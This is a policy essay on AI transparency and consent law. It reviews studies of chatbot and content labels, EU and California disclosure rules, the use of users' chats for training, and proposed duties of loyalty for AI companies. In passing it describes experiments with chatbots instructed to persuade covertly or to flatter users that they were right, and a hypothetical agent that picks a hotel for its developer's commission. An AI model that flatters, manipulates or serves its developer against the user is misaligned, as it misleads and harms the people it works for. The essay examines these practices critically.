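The slightly larger shift in the labelled group does not mean that the label backfired. After adjustment the difference was 0.06 points, and the experiment ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nor did people overlook the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. It simply gave them almost no new information. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% or 99% of people said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. (Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.)

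The longer notice contained useful information that people did not already have. Those who read it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. People do read AI labels, but the labels can still fail because readers often learn nothing from them. Privacy policies have the opposite problem, since hardly anyone reads them even though they may contain facts that would change a reader's mind.

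The result is less encouraging for real campaigns. The participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas people outside a study could leave, or could grow so used to the notice that they stop seeing it, as many do with cookie banners. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Most importantly, they wrote both the chatbot's instructions and the notice, so the notice was true. A campaign that tells its chatbot to hide its purpose has a strong reason to describe that purpose blandly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, and suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor.

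A second experiment suggests that new information is not always enough either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Two other banners warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of them added that this had harmed people's relationships. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but neither made them detectably less sure that they had been right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

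Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests. By the study's preregistered standard, the effect of the two warnings on people's belief that they were right was inconclusive, because the results did not rule out a small but meaningful improvement. Still, any effect was probably smaller than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

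One explanation is that their notice named the exact position the chatbot would push, so people knew what to discount. A warning that a chatbot "may" flatter its users leaves them to work out whether it is flattering them now, and a person who already feels wronged will tend to think the chatbot is right in this case. If this explanation is correct, changing the chatbot makes more sense than changing the warning, as Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend.

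### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels on written messages seem to have as little effect on persuasion as labels on chatbots. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it. The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more authoritative, so a label without it could have a different effect.

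This may not count as a failure. Someone who judges a policy argument on its merits has little reason to change their mind on learning that a machine wrote it. But viewers treat a video as evidence that something happened, so if a video of a politician taking a bribe is fabricated, they need a label that tells them so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that their results don't show whether labels help in a social media feed, where people may not otherwise know who or what made a post.

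The EU has required several of these disclosures since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply. As Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, companies that provide certain AI systems must make sure people know when they are interacting with one, and put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

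In Gao's example, a shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions and target advertisements at them must put up a sign. A customer who notices the sign can accept the cameras or leave, which is the same choice a privacy policy offers.

Nobody has to read the machine-readable marks, because software can detect them. P3P, the failed standard for machine-readable privacy policies, relied on the same idea, but no law required it. The AI Act does require the marks, but this will matter only if authorities enforce it, and enforcement was the weak point of Europe's cookie rules. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for the Act, though this was due in August 2025.

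### Summaries of training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Supporters in the state Assembly argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without this information. The FTC gave much the same reason for privacy notices in 1998.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps between such laws and their aims. One, the specification gap, is the difference between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its data includes personal information. But someone who wants to know whether a model learned from her own medical blog needs a way to submit the text and get a yes or no, which no current law requires. Legislators also made the bill vaguer after industry objections,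 replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and letting developers give the number of data points as a range.

AI disclosure rules also face an enforcement gap. Shen and colleagues test the common comparison between AI disclosures and nutrition labels, and find that nutrition labels are a poor model. When the US Food and Drug Administration checked random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped using random sampling to verify labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading ones. AI disclosures are harder to verify, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice, but usually nobody can tell from a finished model what its developer left out of a data summary.

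AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. The state's attorney general can probably enforce it under general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But a developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a much larger lawsuit. Shen and colleagues point out that a company might therefore rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem known as the impact gap. Consumers may not understand them, and may have no alternative if every capable model was trained on much of the same internet. Companies can also satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. After the US required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, companies listed it on more foods because declaring it carried less risk than leaving it off the label. That made the labels less useful to people with the allergy.

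The first filings under AB 2013 fit this diagnosis. OpenAI posted a short document that mentions publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users and trainers. Google covered everything from its advertising tools to Gemini in one brief statement, which acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three filings is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and forces companies to give up trade secrets. The company also argued that the law does not specify what consumers would gain, so competitors would be the real beneficiaries.

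### Disclosure for expert readers

Shen and colleagues still want developers to make disclosures about their data, but written for journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can work out what the documents mean and tell everyone else. The comparison with privacy notices is weakest here. McDonald and Cranor's figure of 244 hours a year is an objection only to making every consumer read every policy. A disclosure written for experts needs just a few dozen competent readers, one of whom might find a dangerous omission and publicise it.

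California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly works this way. It applies to developers of frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and a report when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law does not rely on chatbot users to read these documents, and hardly any of them will.

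This kind of disclosure relies on the documents being true. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, a far stronger sanction than AB 2013's. But it allows developers to redact trade secrets and does not require an independent audit. An outside researcher can notice that a framework is vague or contradicts an earlier one, but usually can't tell whether the company ran the tests it describes. Shen and colleagues doubt that government agencies have enough AI specialists to check claims about training data, and safety claims are unlikely to be easier to check. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers, and they may be the only people able to compare what a developer published with what it did.

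## Consent to AI training, and the duties proposed in its place

AI developers train their models on what people write, post and upload, but they could ask only some of those people for permission. A company that runs a chatbot or a social network can ask its users at sign-up or by email, and it can change its terms when it wants to do something new with their data. A company that copies pages from the public web usually can't ask, because it doesn't know who wrote most of them or whom they describe. A woman whose former colleague mentioned her illness on a blog ten years ago may have no account with the developer, and so no terms to accept or refuse.

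*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that five of six large US developers acknowledge training on public web data. California's privacy law, the most comprehensive in the US, excludes most publicly available information. The GDPR covers it, and people in Europe can object, but first they have to suspect that a company holds data about them. Meta's objection form for people without accounts also requires supporting documents, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI). Arguments about how well people consent to AI training are therefore mainly about chats and social media posts, where a company could at least ask for consent.

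### Changing the terms

A company that already holds years of chats or posts can try to gain the right to train on them by rewriting its terms. In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the FTC warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reports that the FTC pointed to its old case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. Gateway had changed its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data.

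The warning concerns secrecy and broken promises, so it has little bearing on a company that announces the change to its terms, or on one whose terms were broad enough to cover AI training from the start.

Before 28 August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if they explicitly opted in. That day, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans could now choose whether to let it train on their new and resumed chats. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 28 September to keep using Claude. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, as recorded in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Users who agreed to training also let the company keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days.

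Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, but did not mention in its announcement which option it had preselected. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, an explainer from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller toggle for training that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the toggle also agreed to training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls this a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues do the same in their main text, although one of their footnotes mistakenly reverses the two.

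"Opt-out" is slightly too simple a label, because people had to click something to keep using Claude. The pop-up was also much better than a typical privacy notice, because it was short, appeared inside the product, and let people refuse and keep the service. But the same click accepted the preselected answer and closed the window, so Anthropic can't tell which users wanted to contribute their chats and which just wanted the window to go away. A preselected answer like this would not count as consent under the GDPR, though a company that relies on another legal ground doesn't need consent.

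### What six developers told their users

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used the policies in force in May 2025, plus Anthropic's later change, and concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinner for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention the practice, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep conversations to improve its AI models.

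A person who wanted to check would have had trouble, because nearly every company had left some relevant facts out of its main policy and put them in a separate notice or an FAQ page. OpenAI used at least six documents. King and colleagues found the search hard themselves, and they point out that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the smaller documents.

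OpenAI labelled its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which mentions only a benefit. Google and OpenAI both disclosed elsewhere that human reviewers may read some chats, and Google asked people not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Someone deciding whether to leave the setting on would probably want to know that. This omission is a better reason to criticise the label than the one King and colleagues give, which is that it tries to make people feel guilty about switching the setting off. Their criticism seems harsh, since the label may well be true.

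The companies typically gave business customers a different default, leaving their chats out of training unless the business opted in. Businesses have lawyers and large contracts to negotiate with, so their terms may be a reasonable guide to what consumers would ask for if they could bargain too.

Developers often revise these policies, and several did so while King and colleagues were working. In its summary of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic tells users they can control whether their conversations improve its models, but doesn't say whether the setting is on by default.

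### Meta and its European users

Meta relied on "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent. This GDPR ground lets a company use personal data for its own purposes unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh those purposes. People may object, so in practice it works as an opt-out, even though the GDPR has one of the strictest definitions of consent.

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, about its training plans in March 2024, and paused them in June after the regulator raised concerns. *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (April 2025) announced that Meta would train on adults' public posts and comments, and on questions people ask its Meta AI assistant. Meta would notify users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form.

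Meta also claimed that an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had "affirmed" that its original approach was legal. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) describes the opinion more modestly, as setting out general criteria for regulators to apply. The commission persuaded Meta to make the form easier to use, give people more notice and filter its data.

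Even a successful objection covered only part of a person's data. The HmbBfDI explained that an objection did not cover photos or posts about the person on other people's accounts, because that decision belonged to the account holder. It also said that nobody could object to the use of their chats with Meta AI. By September 2025, the objection form did cover these chats, as a screenshot in *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) shows. Meta promised not to train on private messages between friends unless someone in the conversation shared them with its AI, which meant that one member of a group chat could decide for everyone in it.

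The campaign group noyb (2025), which opposes Meta's plan to train AI on users' data, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data this way, though the other 93% probably include people who didn't mind. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Of all those surveyed, 27% had not heard of the plan at all. It is hard to treat silence as agreement when many of the people who didn't object hadn't known about the plan.

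A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began, and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. The GDPR generally bans processing sensitive information such as health data. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges reasoned that people who publicly post such details about themselves must know that anyone can see them. They were not entirely sure about details posted about someone else, but thought the ban would apply only once that person asked for removal, which puts the burden on people who may not know the post exists.

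Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, finds it convincing and in line with the regulators' views. Pesch thinks the judges never considered what Meta would do with Llama, the general-purpose model it was training, and so could not have assessed the risks. Pesch bases this criticism on the text of the judgment, whereas some of Pesch's other criticisms rest on accounts from two people at the hearing, one of them from the losing side. The criticism about Llama also seems to me the more serious one.

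The ruling followed only a preliminary review in an expedited case, so it is weak authority for the claim that such training is lawful. A court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a second application in August because it thought the application had come too late to be urgent. The European Commission has since proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI.

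### Why a fair question would still be hard to answer

Even if a developer asked every user clearly and made refusing as easy as agreeing, people would still struggle to know what they were agreeing to. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so someone who lets Meta train on her holiday captions may be helping to build a tool that translates menus or one that screens job applicants. The developer can't tell her much about the risk either, because, as King and colleagues note, it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data. There is some risk, because models sometimes memorise what they were trained on. Pesch cites studies in which researchers extracted near-verbatim text and personal contact details from several companies' models.

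She can't fully take her agreement back, either. The HmbBfDI warned that an objection works only for future training, because current technology can't remove the data's influence from a model already trained on it. A developer could retrain the model without her captions, but no company will do that each time somebody changes their mind. Regulators have more power than individuals. The FTC has ordered three companies to delete algorithms along with the personal data behind them, although none developed large language models. Withdrawal can still help, since developers replace their models often and can leave the data out of the next one.

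Training on most conversations probably does very little harm to any one person, because one conversation among billions barely changes a model, and some developers try to remove names and other identifying details first. The stored transcripts seem more dangerous than the model, because hackers can steal them, courts can demand them and a failing company can sell them.

Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Under US bankruptcy law, what happens to customers' data depends heavily on the company's privacy policy. If the policy promised not to pass personal data to outsiders, a sale that breaks the promise needs extra scrutiny from an ombudsman and the court. If it allowed transfers, as many policies do, the company can argue that its users have already agreed. Forty-two state attorneys general still objected to the sale of users' chats, as TechSpot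 reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). With such an objection, states ask the court to decide what should happen to the chats now, regardless of what users accepted when they signed up.

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needs court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that user data would transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Whether a user's data is transferred therefore depends on age, not on anything the user chose. Adults who confided in a chatbot in 2024 had agreed, at most, that an unknown company might later own their transcripts.

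### Companies as fiduciaries

The main alternatives to consent borrow from the law on doctors and lawyers. A patient tells her doctor things she would tell nobody else, and she can't judge whether he uses them well. The law therefore makes him a fiduciary, someone who must act in her interests, and she can't waive that duty entirely by signing a form. Jack Balkin, a constitutional law scholar, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that many online companies are in a similar position. They invite people's trust, learn a great deal about them and are hard to monitor, so they should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin also favored this model because US courts often treat limits on sharing information as limits on speech, but have long accepted that lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential.

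Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of a company like Facebook already owe a duty to its shareholders, and that a company can't be loyal to both shareholders and users if it makes money by keeping users scrolling and selling their attention. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but these are much less central to their work. Khan and Pozen also found the proposed duties too vague to predict what they would forbid, and worried that the idea would distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' power.

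Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to shareholders never allow directors to break the law, so a new legal duty to users would come first. I find this convincing as a matter of law. (Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders.) The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because a strict duty of loyalty might outlaw targeted advertising, which Balkin did not intend, and a loose one might change very little.

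Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a company is disloyal when it trains AI on its users' chats, because the company gains something valuable but the users also get a better chatbot. They would more easily find disloyalty if a user asked an AI agent to book the best hotel for his money and it picked the one paying its developer the highest commission. A disclosure rule would allow this if the developer mentioned commissions somewhere, but a duty of loyalty would require the agent to pick the better hotel.

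### Loyalty whatever the user clicked

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the loyalty part of the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their duty would stop companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them, whatever terms those people had accepted. They also think the duty would help Americans who sue over privacy. These plaintiffs often lose because they can't prove a concrete injury, but the law has long treated a betrayal of trust as a wrong in itself.

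A few lawmakers have tried to write a duty of loyalty into law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that stalled in 2022, had a title called "Duty of Loyalty", which consisted mostly of limits on data collection and a list of restricted practices. In North Carolina, a 2025 Senate bill (SB 624) would forbid companies to design chatbots, or process data from them, in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. New York's October 2026 ban on flattery and other "unsafe" features for minors doesn't use the word "loyalty", but it addresses some of the same concerns and is easier to follow because it names the conduct it prohibits.

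In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove argues that most consent to data use is partly a fiction, in Europe as well as the US, and that better forms won't make it real. He would therefore keep consent but have the law treat it as a weak and limited licence that a regulator could find invalid. A company relying on consent would have to obtain it appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, avoid unreasonable risks and be loyal to them.

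Under this approach, a click on Anthropic's pop-up might allow ordinary training on filtered chats but not the sale of those chats. A company could not be sure in advance what its licence covered, which is a real burden, especially for a small firm with few lawyers. Solove wants some of that uncertainty because it gives companies a reason to be careful.

### Applying the duties to AI

*Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, argues that lawmakers keep choosing four kinds of AI rule that are useful but insufficient: transparency, technical fixes such as reducing bias, voluntary ethics codes, and individual control. They support transparency as a foundation for other rules, but they think disclosure laws such as AB 2013 offer little protection on their own, because someone who learns what a system does may have no power to change it. They criticize individual control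 more harshly, because when the law accepts a click as permission, companies have a reason to hide the risks and keep asking until people click.

Their example is facial recognition. While lawmakers asked for transparency, less bias and consent, companies collected faces from across the open web. Reducing bias may even have made things worse, in their view, because a more accurate system is more useful to anyone who wants to track people. Rules about how to use such a system also presuppose that it should exist. Hartzog had made the same point to senators in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), asking them to require a sound basis before companies deploy a technology.

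They would therefore add duties of loyalty and care, rules on design, bans on the most dangerous systems, and a right for individuals to sue. The duties would be stricter when users are more vulnerable, so the maker of a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers would owe its users more than the maker of a spreadsheet tool. One model for the duty of care is a Connecticut bill that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It passed the state Senate in 2024 but failed under the threat of a veto.

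*Against AI Half Measures* has much better evidence for its criticism of disclosure and control than for its remedy, duties of loyalty. Decades of experience with privacy notices support the criticism. Hartzog and colleagues defend loyalty duties mainly by pointing to their long history in other professions, but a company with a few hundred million users is quite different from a doctor with a few hundred patients. Loyalty duties would also need regulators or courts willing to enforce them, and Europe's cookie rules went largely unenforced for years.

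### The case for choice

Defenders of consent object that these duties would let somebody else decide what is good for users. For example, a widower might talk to a companion chatbot for four hours every evening and call it the best part of his day. A judge applying a duty of loyalty might find that the company had exploited his loneliness, even if the widower disagreed and was right.

Hartzog and colleagues reply that a duty of loyalty can widen people's choices, because people who know the fine print can't hurt them are free to try more things. That is a good answer when the danger is hidden, as with a secret commission or a later sale of their transcripts, because hardly anyone wants those and a ban takes away little. The argument doesn't apply to the widower, who knows what he is getting and wants it.

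Training data raises a milder version of the problem. King and colleagues want the law to require opt-in consent, which would still let people contribute. But if noyb's 7% is any guide, few would, and those few might not resemble everyone else. Meta argues that its models need European posts to learn local dialects, humour and references. A speaker of a small regional language might well want future chatbots to understand her. An opt-in rule would let her offer her own posts, but it could leave the developer with too few posts from other speakers to be of much use.
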